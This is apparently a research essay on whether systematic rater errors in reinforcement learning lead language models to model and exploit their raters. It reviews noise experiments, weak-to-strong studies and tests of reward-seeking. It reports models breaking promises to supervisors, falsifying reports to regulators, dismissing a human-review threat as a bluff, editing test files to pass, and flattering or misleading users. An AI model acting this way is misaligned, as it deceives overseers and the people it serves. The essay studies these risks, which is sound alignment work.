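The second claim, that the heuristic earns nearly all the available reward, fails on tasks that are too hard for the policy. A policy that cannot write a correct program can still write one that looks correct. That adds another term to the reward gap:

$$G = d\,b + f\,a - c$$

Here $f$ is the share of prompts on which the policy cannot give a good response, and $a$ is the average extra reward it gets on those prompts by making a bad response convincing. If the policy fails on 20% of prompts and gains an average of half a point on them, this term adds 0.1. Adding the earlier 0.02 from divergent prompts brings the total gap to 0.12 before deductions, and five-sixths of that comes from the policy's failures.

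Divergence rates can miss the pressure to model the rater. If a rater compares two equally wrong programs and picks the more convincing one, the label isn't an error, because neither program is better by the reference judgement. But the label still trains the reward model to favour wrong programs that look convincing. Raters could pick the better response whenever there was one, giving a divergence rate of zero, and still create a strong incentive to disguise failure.

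Not Relevant's argument assumed a model that can reliably do what people want. That assumption is reasonable for a chatbot answering simple questions, but less so for a model training on research plans or large software projects. Developers keep adding harder tasks as models master the easier ones.

### How long a small gap takes to matter

A small positive gap favours rater-modelling but doesn't determine how fast it spreads. Let $p$ be the share of responses that the policy produces by modelling the rater. The replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how a favourable trait spreads through a population, gives

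$$\frac{dp}{dt} = p(1-p)\,G$$

Under this equation the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, rise by $G$ per unit of time. If rater-modelling starts at 0.01% of responses, the log-odds start at −9.21 and reach zero when rater-modelling accounts for half of responses. That takes $9.21/G$ units of time, or about 460 when the gap $G$ is 0.02 and 46 when it is 0.2.

Plain gradient ascent, which adjusts a parameter in whatever direction raises expected reward, can be much slower. Suppose one parameter $\theta$ controls $p$ through the sigmoid function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\theta})$. The expected reward then changes with $\theta$ at a rate of $p(1-p)G$, and $p$ itself changes with $\theta$ at a rate of $p(1-p)$. Multiplying the two gives

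$$\frac{dp}{dt} = [p(1-p)]^2\,G$$

The time needed to get from a starting share $p_0$ to one half is

$$\frac{1}{G}\left[\frac{1}{p_0} - \frac{1}{1-p_0} + 2\ln\frac{1-p_0}{p_0}\right]$$

The table compares the two equations.

| Starting share | Reward gap | Time to one half, replicator equation | Time to one half, gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 | 230 | 5,400 |
| 1% | 0.2 | 23 | 540 |
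| 0.01% | 0.02 | 460 | 500,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.2 | 46 | 50,000 |
| 0.0001% | 0.02 | 690 | 50 million |
| 0.0001% | 0.2 | 69 | 5 million |

Under both equations, a gap one-tenth as large makes the change take ten times as long but doesn't prevent it. The starting share matters much more under gradient ascent than under the replicator equation. If rater-modelling is 100 times rarer at the start, the change takes about 100 times as long under gradient ascent, but only 230 units longer under the replicator equation when the gap is 0.02.

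These units aren't training steps, and we don't know which equation better describes a large language model. Many developers use optimizers that enlarge small updates, so the change could be faster than under plain gradient ascent.

The slow start also makes the change hard to notice. Under gradient ascent, with a gap of 0.02 and a starting share of 0.01%, rater-modelling would account for only about 0.02% of responses halfway through the 500,000 units, so an auditor who checked then would probably conclude that nothing was happening.

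Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (2026) gives a similar example with three possible actions. The model can fail and get no reward, attempt the task faithfully, which works 80% of the time, or use a hack, which always works. When the faithful attempt and the hack started out equally likely, training led to the hack. When the hack started out rarer, the model learned the faithful attempt first but switched to the hack after enough further training. Once failures have disappeared, Geodesic's equations reduce to gradient ascent at twice the speed shown in the table.

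Geodesic shows that when two actions earn the same reward, the one that starts out more common increases its lead. A goodness heuristic that started out more common would therefore stay ahead if the reward gap were zero. Geodesic warns that these models, which have only a few actions and one task, don't prove that the same thing happens in language models.

### A strategy must succeed before it can spread

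The equations describe a policy that changes smoothly, but a real policy learns from a limited number of attempts. If it never models the rater on a prompt where doing so would get a higher reward, training cannot reinforce that behavior.

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this by training small language models from scratch on puzzle games. In a typical puzzle, a key usually opens a chest, but occasionally the lock has changed and only a hammer works. The key also fails 20% of the time by chance, so one failure is weak evidence that the lock has changed. After two failures, the hammer is more likely to work.

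The researchers varied how often the original training games showed a player switching tools at the right moment. When the switch appeared in one in 23 decisions made after two failures, 21 of 30 models learned it during reinforcement learning, but none of 90 did when it appeared in one in 232 or less often. Reinforcement learning made the switch rarer in those runs, cutting the small probability that the models had given to the hammer by a quarter to a half, because using the key still won most games.

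Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then gave models four or eight times as much training at the one-in-232 level, and 15 of 20 learned to switch. So although the earlier result seems to favor a goodness heuristic that wins on nearly every prompt, that advantage may not last with more training.

In the training method, the model attempts each problem several times, and the update depends on how each attempt did compared with the rest of its group. The model learns nothing from a group if every attempt wins or every attempt loses. A run's chance of learning the switch could therefore be predicted from the expected number of groups with at least one winning attempt that used the new action. The chance was 50% with about 35 such groups, 10% with ten, and 90% with 80.

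As a rough calculation, suppose rater-modelling earns extra reward on 2% of prompts, the policy uses it in one attempt out of 10,000, and each group has 16 attempts. About 0.16% of groups would include a rater-modelling attempt, and 2% of those would be on a prompt where it earns extra reward. Getting 35 such groups would take 1.1 million groups, or 17.5 million attempts. At a divergence rate of 20% instead of 2%, it would take 1.75 million attempts.

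Recent training runs are larger than that. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a reinforcement learning run with over 100 million attempts in four weeks. On the same assumptions, a run of that size would include about 200 successful groups at a 2% divergence rate, but only about ten at 0.1%. These numbers illustrate scale and are not a forecast for Beam, which Reflection trained mainly for coding, reasoning and agentic work. The threshold of 35 comes from tiny models, and it changed with learning rate, optimizer and model size.

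In the appendices, Cotra challenges optimists to repeatedly predict particular ways in which training will fail to use an ability that earns more reward. Cotra would worry less if researchers could do this. The study's count of successful groups predicts one such failure, but more training often corrected it, so the result supports only a temporary form of optimism.

*Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) argues that reinforcement strengthens whatever led an AI to earn reward. If the AI is rewarded for putting away rubbish, this could include a routine for recognising rubbish. Thoughts about reward get stronger only if the AI was already having them when it earned the reward. The essay adds that selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. So training favours good responses as strongly as responses designed for approval, except where raters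 prefer a worse response.

The essay is about AIs that value reward for its own sake, which is a stronger condition than modelling the rater. It also allows for exceptions, since training on many kinds of task might reinforce thoughts about reward on all of them but each specialised skill on only a few. The essay leaves open how starting from a pretrained language model would affect its argument.

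### Do early habits last?

Even if an AI begins to model its raters during training, a heuristic for good behaviour that it has already learned might counteract this. Cotra's appendices include an analogy to teaching children not to steal. Adults easily catch young children who try, so the children learn that stealing is wrong. Most of them still don't steal as adults, even when they could get away with it. An AI might likewise learn to dislike clever tricks while it is too weak to hide them.

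Cotra gives two replies. First, training might instead instil some other habit that happened to earn reward early on, such as curiosity, and even a real dislike of tricks would probably not survive "consistent and significant rewards for deception". Second, unlike a young child, a pretrained model has read about reinforcement learning and may already understand reward, so it could start playing the training game almost immediately.

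The first reply is weaker when divergence is rare, because the two sides dispute whether the rewards for deception are consistent and significant. Chatbot developers also don't have to rely on luck to produce a good habit, because they usually train the model on examples of good responses before reinforcement learning. But those examples can include flattery, and the three small open models described in an earlier section already had most of their sycophancy before any preference training. The early habit may therefore combine giving good responses with pleasing the user.

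The second reply is stronger because it concerns the starting share. If pretraining made rater-modelling account for 1% of responses instead of 0.01%, gradient ascent with a gap of 0.02 would raise that share to one half in 5,400 units of time instead of 500,000. But pretraining also teaches a model what honest and helpful answers look like, so it could strengthen both tendencies.

A commenter called cfoster0 gave a different reason to expect early habits to last. An AI acts before it receives the reward for that action, but it can see concrete things, such as a finish line ahead, when it decides. Training should therefore attach its motives to those things first. An AI that already cared about them would have no reason to adopt reward as a goal later, and some reason to avoid it. Richard Ngo thought the disagreement might be about how much pressure it takes to teach an abstract goal like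 reward when more concrete goals are easier to learn.

These objections count against a sudden switch to valuing reward itself. They are weaker against modelling the rater, because what a rater will approve is often predictable from the prompt. Gradient descent can also change the AI's habits without the AI choosing them. When a sceptical reader asked whether developers would throw out an impressive AI for missing a reward, Cotra answered that gradient descent did the selecting.

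Cotra thinks it is dangerous to bet that deep learning will be strong enough to produce a transformative AI but too weak to find a strategy that predictably and consistently gets more reward. She accepts that gradient descent may miss the best strategy in many odd ways, but doubts that these will be the ways most convenient for us. The argument from low divergence assumes less, because gradient descent can work normally and still take a long time to act on a small difference in reward.

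### Exceptions or a new objective

Not Relevant's second question is still open, because a policy can earn the extra reward from rater mistakes without a general model of its raters. It could keep its goodness heuristic and add exceptions, such as "agree with the user on this topic".

Suppose the 2% of prompts where raters favour a worse response are spread evenly over 20 topics. An exception for one topic applies to 0.1% of prompts and has a gap of 0.001, while general rater-modelling gains on all 20 and has a gap of 0.02. But exceptions may start out much more common. If the policy already agrees wrongly 10% of the time on each topic, and general rater-modelling starts at 0.01%, the times to reach one half are:

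| Change | Replicator equation | Gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|
| General rater-modelling | 460 | 500,000 |
| An exception for each topic | 2,200 | 13,000 |

General rater-modelling spreads first under the replicator equation, while the exceptions spread first under gradient ascent. Whichever spreads first removes most of the reward for the other. Once the policy agrees with the raters on all 20 topics, predicting their views earns no further reward, at least until training introduces new topics. A developer would see the same flattery in training either way. On an unfamiliar topic, however, a policy with 20 exceptions would still give its best answer, while a rater-modelling policy would work out what the rater wanted to hear.

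The commenter Not Relevant expected something like the patchwork. They divided "be honest and friendly" into separate aims, such as being polite, not hurting anyone, and telling Stalinists the truth about what Stalin did, and thought a model would learn some of these wrongly but others reliably.

Experiments have produced both kinds of change. The policy described in the previous section gave harmful advice to simulated users it could identify as gullible and behaved normally with everyone else, which is an exception for one type of person. In the puzzle study, the change was usually general. Of 210 models, 138 learned to switch tools on none of the nine puzzle types, 53 learned it on all nine, and 19 learned it on some. One model never tried the alternative tool on one puzzle type during training, but its tendency to switch on that type still rose by 93 percentage points.

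That result contradicts the fourth claim, that training changes a policy only as far as the change earns reward, because the behaviour spread to a puzzle where it had earned none. However, all nine puzzles had a usual tool and one alternative, so a single rule covered them. Flattering someone about politics and hiding a bug behind neat comments have much less in common than the puzzles do.

*Physics of RL* (2026) is a mathematical model of when a general strategy should beat local ones. Its general strategy is reward-seeking, which means habitually reasoning about how to obtain reward and then acting on that reasoning. Where a rater supplies the reward, this would include rater-modelling. In each training environment, the expected reward is

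$$R = p\,s + (1-p)\,\ell$$

where $p$ is the chance that the model reasons about reward, $s$ is its average reward when it does, and $\ell$ is its average reward when it relies on a local skill. The difference $s - \ell$ is the "skill gap". Both kinds of skill improve with use and can eventually earn full reward. In a single environment, the local skill may therefore catch up before reward-seeking has spread. Reward-seeking wins if it starts with a large enough advantage and the local skill improves slowly, or if its own skill improves very fast.

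Adding environments can change the outcome. If reasoning about reward in one environment makes it more likely in others, while local skills help only where the model learned them, reward-seeking benefits from training on all the environments at once. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments are needed for it to become dominant, and the relationship is close to a straight line on a log-log plot. Simulations of up to 10,000 environments, with varying degrees of similarity, showed the same pattern.

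In her appendices, Cotra made the same prediction without the mathematics. If training is narrow, a developer might be able to ensure that a simple rule like "be helpful, honest and harmless" always earns the most reward. But if training is varied and full of tricky cases, figuring out how to maximise reward should work better than following a fixed rule. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) proposes a similar hypothesis, that tracking the grader earns high reward under almost any reward function.

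*Physics of RL* sorts every attempt into reward-seeking or not, adds up the effects of different environments in a simple way, and assumes that improving a local skill does not increase reward-seeking. It calls these assumptions strong and unrealistic, and proposes testing them on language models in which researchers can set the skill gap and the starting propensity. Its prediction about variety also requires reward-seeking to have an advantage on average and to transfer at least as well as local skills do.

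Those conditions limit what the model implies about a goodness heuristic, which isn't a local skill, since checking facts and answering the question asked are useful on almost every task. One commenter on the post noted that arithmetic also generalises well without being reward-seeking. The model is more informative about competition between rater-modelling and a long list of exceptions. More varied training would require more exceptions, and so favour a policy that can work them out from a general picture of its raters.

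Another commenter wanted the argument to account for the extra reasoning that reward-seeking requires. If reward-seeking depends on the local skills anyway, that reasoning may not be worth doing. But reward-seeking could be more efficient if it saves the model from learning hundreds of separate skills.

Training could cause trouble even if it replaced only part of the objective. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) considers AIs that pursue reward or some similar measure of success, and attributes much of the danger to those that do so only partly and are otherwise benign. A policy would fit that description if it modelled its raters when writing research plans, where its failures are hard to spot, and followed the goodness heuristic everywhere else.

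## What models learn from labels that are sometimes wrong

The equations in the previous section predict how rater mistakes should affect a model, but real training may differ. Researchers have tested parts of this prediction by adding wrong labels to training data, or by training a strong model on a weak model's labels, and then checking whether the trained model followed the intended rule or copied the mistakes.

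### Random errors mostly cancel out

Image classifiers can learn from data in which most of the labels are wrong. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one (*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, 2017). A random label is right one time in ten, so about 11 labels in every 101 were correct. The best network identified 91% of the digits in a clean test set.

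A network can learn from data with many random labels because their effects roughly cancel, while correct labels all push it in the same direction. But it needs more correct labels as the proportion of random ones rises. To reach 90% accuracy, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

A preference pair has only two possible labels, so a random error flips the choice. If raters choose response A with probability $p$, and random slips then flip a share $f$ of the labels, the probability that a label favours A becomes

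$$p' = (1-f)\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

If raters choose A 80% of the time, the fitted difference in reward is 1.39. Flipping 30% of the labels lowers A's share to 62% and the difference to 0.49. Flipping 45% lowers A's share to 53% and the difference to 0.12. The difference keeps the right sign until the flip rate, $f$, reaches 50%. However, A's margin above 50% shrinks in proportion to $1-2f$, so a developer needs roughly $1/(1-2f)^2$ times as many labels to measure it equally well. That is about six times as many at a flip rate of 30%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

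Shen and colleagues flipped labels in four preference datasets. With 30% of labels flipped, reward models kept between 78.9% and 95.4% of their best accuracy, but random guessing would have kept at least half. Accuracy therefore suffered more than the paper suggests when it concludes that reward models were unaffected until the flip rate reached 30% to 40%. The models' estimated probabilities also moved towards 50%, as the formula predicts.

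The worst result came from Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's data, where it kept 78.9% of its best accuracy. If that best was about 70%, which is typical for this dataset, its accuracy fell to about 55%, barely better than chance. One likely reason is that Anthropic's labels already contained many errors. If 24% of them were wrong, flipping 30% of all labels at random would raise the error rate to about 40%.

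*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found a similar decline. Its reward models scored 0.804 on RewardBench when 25% of their training labels were random, 0.757 at 50%, 0.722 at 75% and 0.532 at 100%. About half of random labels are wrong, so the error rates were roughly 12%, 25%, 37% and 50%. It also reports that "systematic shift" noise did almost no harm, but there the term means calibration errors, not a preference for one kind of response.

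In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) measured how wrong labels affect the trained model. They treated a large reward model's choices as correct, flipped some of them, and trained a small language model on the results, using a method that learns directly from preference pairs without a separate reward model. They then counted how often the large reward model rated the trained model's responses above those of the starting model.

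Adding ten points of noise lowered the policy's win rate by less than ten points when the noise rate was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still improved the policy slightly at 45% noise and made it worse at 50%. The sharp fall above 40% fits the formula, because the number of labels needed rises fastest in that range. Increasing the penalty for moving away from the starting model didn't generally help.

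Gao and colleagues tried three kinds of label noise. One flipped choices at a fixed rate, another mostly flipped choices between similar responses, and the last added a random amount to each response's score before comparing them. All three did similar harm at the same rate, so the researchers concluded that only the rate matters. But none of the three favoured a recognisable kind of response, so the conclusion covers only errors that a policy could not learn to exploit.

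### Errors that follow a pattern

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, describes human raters' errors as "regular, compactly describable, predictable" at the start of the dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*. A model that learns to predict raters perfectly will therefore learn their errors too.

Zack Davis sets this argument against the noise experiments in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between the optimistic Simplicia and the pessimistic Doomimir. Doomimir says that raters' mistakes push a model towards "playing the training game". Simplicia finds this philosophically plausible, but points out that digit classifiers can still learn from 20 noisy labels for every correct one, as long as the correct label is slightly more common than any single wrong one. She asks why biased ratings wouldn't just make a model slightly worse.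 Doomimir says he has empirical evidence, but the dialogue ends before he can give it.

Simplicia's example matches a second experiment by Rolnick and colleagues, in which the wrong labels followed a pattern. Some digits were used as wrong labels more often than others, such as those that people and networks easily confuse with the correct digit. Accuracy stayed high until the most common wrong label was about as common as the correct one. But the pattern depended only on which digit an image showed, not on how it was written, so the correct label was still the most common one in every recognisable group of images.

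Rater errors can break that condition. Suppose 2% of the images are sevens with a bar through the stem, and annotators label 80% of these as fours but label every other digit correctly. Only 1.6% of the labels are wrong, compared with about 86% in the experiment that Simplicia mentions. Yet a network that can detect the bar will learn to classify these sevens as fours, and more labels will only make it more confident. Simplicia's evidence therefore doesn't answer Yudkowsky's argument, although it shows that the overall error rate is a poor guide to what a model will learn.

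In *Reward Modeling Requires Automatic Adjustment Based on Data Quality*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) ranked Anthropic's pairs by how strongly ten reward models agreed with the label, then trained new reward models on separate tenths of the ranked data. Models trained on either of the two lowest tenths, where wrong labels dominated, scored below chance on ordinary pairs. The selection partly guaranteed this result, because those tenths held the pairs whose labels contradicted what the ten reward models had learned. Still, it shows that a reward model will learn a reversed rule if the labels consistently support one.

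A pattern can be much weaker than this and still affect training. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of a shift in raters' condition that moves a preference from 50% to 53%. The favoured response then scores 0.12 higher under the Bradley–Terry formula. A three-point shift is hard to see in 100 comparisons but can be distinguished from chance in about 1,100, and large datasets may contain that many pairs of a common type.

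Methods for correcting noisy labels often assume the same error rate for every pair. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula for $p'$ but lets the error rate $f$ differ from pair to pair. It estimates $f$ from the length of the responses, how predictable their wording is and how far apart the model scores them. When the estimate passes 50%, training can treat the label as reversed.

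This method comes closer to how people make mistakes, but its estimated error rate would be the same if the two responses swapped places. It can represent raters who make more errors when the lengths differ greatly, but not raters who favour the longer response. If raters always chose the longer response, they would be right when it was better and wrong when it was worse, yet the method would assign both cases the same error rate. It therefore protects better against careless errors than against consistent habits, such as favouring length, that a policy could exploit.

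The participants in *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* also disagree about how much harm learned errors would do. One asks why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction should be catastrophic, since training also rewards responses that really are good. The other replies that an approximation would be fine if it were close everywhere, but human ratings are far off in some situations, and strong optimization will lead to those. The second participant expects a trained AI to understand what makes people happy but to aim at the rating process instead. The first gives the milder example of deciding to maximise the number of pages they read each day and then drifting towards lighter books.

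Davis, writing as Simplicia in the comments on the dialogue, asked why GPT-4 didn't try to bribe or threaten its raters when it clearly knew what bribery was. A reader, writing as Doomimir, answered that raters know a chatbot can't pay them, so training wouldn't favour bribes but would favour tricks that work. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, people accepted more of a model's wrong answers after it was trained. This supports the point about tricks, but it doesn't show that the model came to aim at approval in general.

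### Strong models that learn from weak ones

Even if raters' errors are learnable, a capable model might not learn them, because it can already judge responses more accurately than the raters can. OpenAI tested a version of this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). It trained a small language model on correct labels, used that model to label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. The small model stands in for fallible human raters, and the larger one for an AI more capable than they are.

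The study measures the share of the gap between the two models that the larger one recovers:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{student with correct labels} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

Each term is an accuracy. A student that copied every mistake would score zero, and one that ignored them all could reach 1. On standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. Students trained as reward models for ChatGPT did much worse, usually recovering about 10% and almost never more than 20%.

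The students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some of the supervisors' errors. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy as a reward model often rose and then fell before it had seen all the training data once. Stopping when accuracy peaked would have recovered about five more percentage points of the gap. The student seems to have applied what it had already learned at the start of training, then copied more of its supervisor's mistakes as training continued.

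Yet larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller students did. Adding a training term that reinforced the student's own confident predictions reduced copying further. With the smallest supervisor and largest student, this term raised the median share of the gap recovered on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) similarly proposes retraining the student on the examples where it is most confident when the supervisor has systematic biases. Neither method should help much where the student confidently makes the same errors as its supervisor.

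More recent theory explains why the type of error matters. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, study a simple kind of student that can learn only certain patterns. They split a supervisor's error into a part $e_{\text{in}}$ that fits those patterns and a part $e_{\text{out}}$ that doesn't. The average squared errors are then

$$\text{supervisor} = \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2 + \|e_{\text{out}}\|^2, \qquad \text{student} = A + \|e_{\text{in}}\|^2$$

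where $A$ is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The student filters out the second part of the supervisor's error and inherits the first in full. In one of their examples, supervisors have the same average error of 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

A student model filters out almost all of the error caused by raters' lapses of attention, but it inherits their bias towards confident prose because a language model can easily recognise that style. Li and Cai also prove that no amount of unlabelled data can reveal which situation a developer is in, so some labels from a reliable source are necessary.

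By this theory, a more capable student should inherit more of its supervisor's errors, since it can represent more kinds of error, but OpenAI's larger students inherited fewer. The theory describes a student that fits the labels as closely as it can, whereas OpenAI's students had limited data and a great deal of prior knowledge. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists explanations others have proposed for why students outperform their supervisors, one of which is that training stops before the student has learned all the errors. If that is the main reason, longer training would remove the advantage. Human mistakes may also be easier to copy than a small network's, because language models are trained on so many of them.

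### Do trained models act on what they think a grader rewards?

A model can copy its raters' errors without representing the raters at all. To test whether training produces something more like a representation of the raters, researchers need to change what a model believes about its judge and check whether its behaviour changes to match. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, did this in July 2026. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what its grader rewards.

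The researchers fine-tuned each model on thousands of invented documents, including news articles, textbooks and company memos, that treated the grader's preference as a known fact. They did not state the preference in a prompt because capable models often recognise such statements as tests. In one set of documents, the grader gave higher scores to Python code that used list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list), while users preferred ordinary loops. They trained a second copy of the same model on documents with the two preferences reversed. The documents never described AI models acting on these preferences, so the models being trained had no behaviour to imitate.

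The two copies are needed because a model might write list comprehensions after learning that the grader likes them simply because it infers that users like them too. Setting the grader against the users rules this out. The measure is the difference between the copies:

$$\text{grader gap} = R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users want not-}f) - R(\text{grader wants not-}f,\ \text{users want } f)$$

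where $R$ is how often the model's code has feature $f$. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers also set the grader against OpenAI's leadership and against an invented EU law.

They applied this to four saved versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, from different points in a reinforcement learning run that trained only for capabilities, not safety. On average across 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during training, while the gaps between users, leadership and EU law changed comparatively little. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, the full paper, adds that the increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

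Another test gave the model a reason to be dishonest. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could complete its task only by using that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

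The late version had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so the beliefs didn't make it more dishonest. It did become much more honest when it thought the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, had similar results.

To check the method, the researchers trained versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, each to please the grader, the users or the leadership. The method identified the right target every time on short Python tasks, but on the other three tests, the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader.

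The study also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks where editing the test files was enough to pass. The average grader gap on the choice between comprehensions and loops rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. This is the closest the study comes to measuring the effect of a flawed grader, but it compared these models with the originals, which hadn't gone through the extra reinforcement learning. A model trained on the same tasks with tests it couldn't edit would show how much of the increase came from the flaw.

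*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* looks at the same o3 run with a much simpler task. The model has to output a number, and a hint in the prompt indicates that an answer contrary to the instructions will earn reward. The late version followed the hint more often than the early version or OpenAI's released o3. It did so whether the hint mentioned a "reward", a "score" or a "grade", but not when it mentioned a "cost" or a "loss". It also worked out a hint written in a notoriously unreadable programming language.

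The late version sometimes followed the hint even after the researchers told it that they didn't want this and that a human would review its reasoning. In some of those cases, it reasoned that the threat of review was probably a bluff. The released o3's lower rate may mean that safety training reduces the tendency, but commenters disagreed about whether the training removes the cause or teaches the model to recognise such tests. They also disagreed about whether the model pursued reward for its own sake or as a means to something else.

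These experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to what it thinks a grader wants, but weak evidence about rater error. The grader in the invented documents was a program that scores code, and the o3 results come from a single training run. Frontier models are trained on both human ratings and automatic rewards, so when one of them reasons about what its grader wants, we can't attribute that to raters' mistakes alone. Such reasoning might appear even with a grader that never made a mistake, since modelling the rater and following the goodness heuristic would then earn the same reward.

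### An experiment that would test the argument

A direct test would vary how often raters predictably prefer a worse response and when in training they start to. The noise experiments above vary the error rate, but their errors have no pattern a model could exploit. The o3 study measures a general tendency to follow a grader, but doesn't control how often the grader was wrong.

*ABC-Align* (2026) describes a simulation that could serve as a starting point. Each response is a list of 20 random numbers, and its true reward is a weighted sum of them. A biased teacher adds an error of size $\mu$ to the weights, always in the same direction. If that direction is at right angles to the true weights, the teacher prefers the worse response in a share

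$$d \approx \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\frac{\mu}{\sqrt{20}}$$

of pairs. Setting $\mu$ to 0.28 gives a predictable divergence rate of 2%, and setting it to 3.2 gives 20%. At low settings, though, the teacher is wrong only about pairs that are nearly equal, so the cost of each error rises along with the rate. A better test would set the two separately, because the reward gap depends on both.

Researchers could train a language model on questions with known answers, using a simulated rater that nearly always prefers the correct answer. On one recognisable kind of question, such as those from anxious patients, the rater would prefer a false but reassuring answer. These questions could make up 0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% or 20% of the training data. In half of the runs the rater would have this bias from the start, and in the other half only after the model's accuracy had stopped improving. Both halves would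 need the same number of biased labels, or the late runs might look safer because they contained fewer. Further runs would have the same number of wrong labels, spread at random.

The model would almost certainly learn to reassure anxious patients if their questions were common enough. The important measurement is how it answers other questions. Researchers could adapt the method of Højmark and colleagues by giving two copies of each trained model opposite beliefs about a new rater preference, such as whether raters prefer answers that include dates. A model that had learned to predict its raters should follow the preference it believes they have, while one that had learned only an exception for anxious patients should respond no more than a model trained with random errors.

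If the argument from low divergence is right, models trained at the lowest error rates should match those trained with random errors, especially when the rater's habit began late. Cotra's view implies that the two should differ at any error rate above zero, given enough training. Researchers could also compare one habit that affects 2% of questions with 20 unrelated habits that affect 0.1% each, since varied errors may make a model more likely to learn a general strategy than a list of exceptions.

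With three repeats of each combination, the main design needs 30 training runs and 60 fine-tuned copies, fewer than the 144 copies used for the coding-style results for o3. The length of the runs is a bigger obstacle. If each error is worth the same reward, a habit that affects 1% of questions should take about 20 times as long to change the model as one that affects 20%, so seeing no effect at 1% in a short run would be weak evidence against an effect in a longer one.
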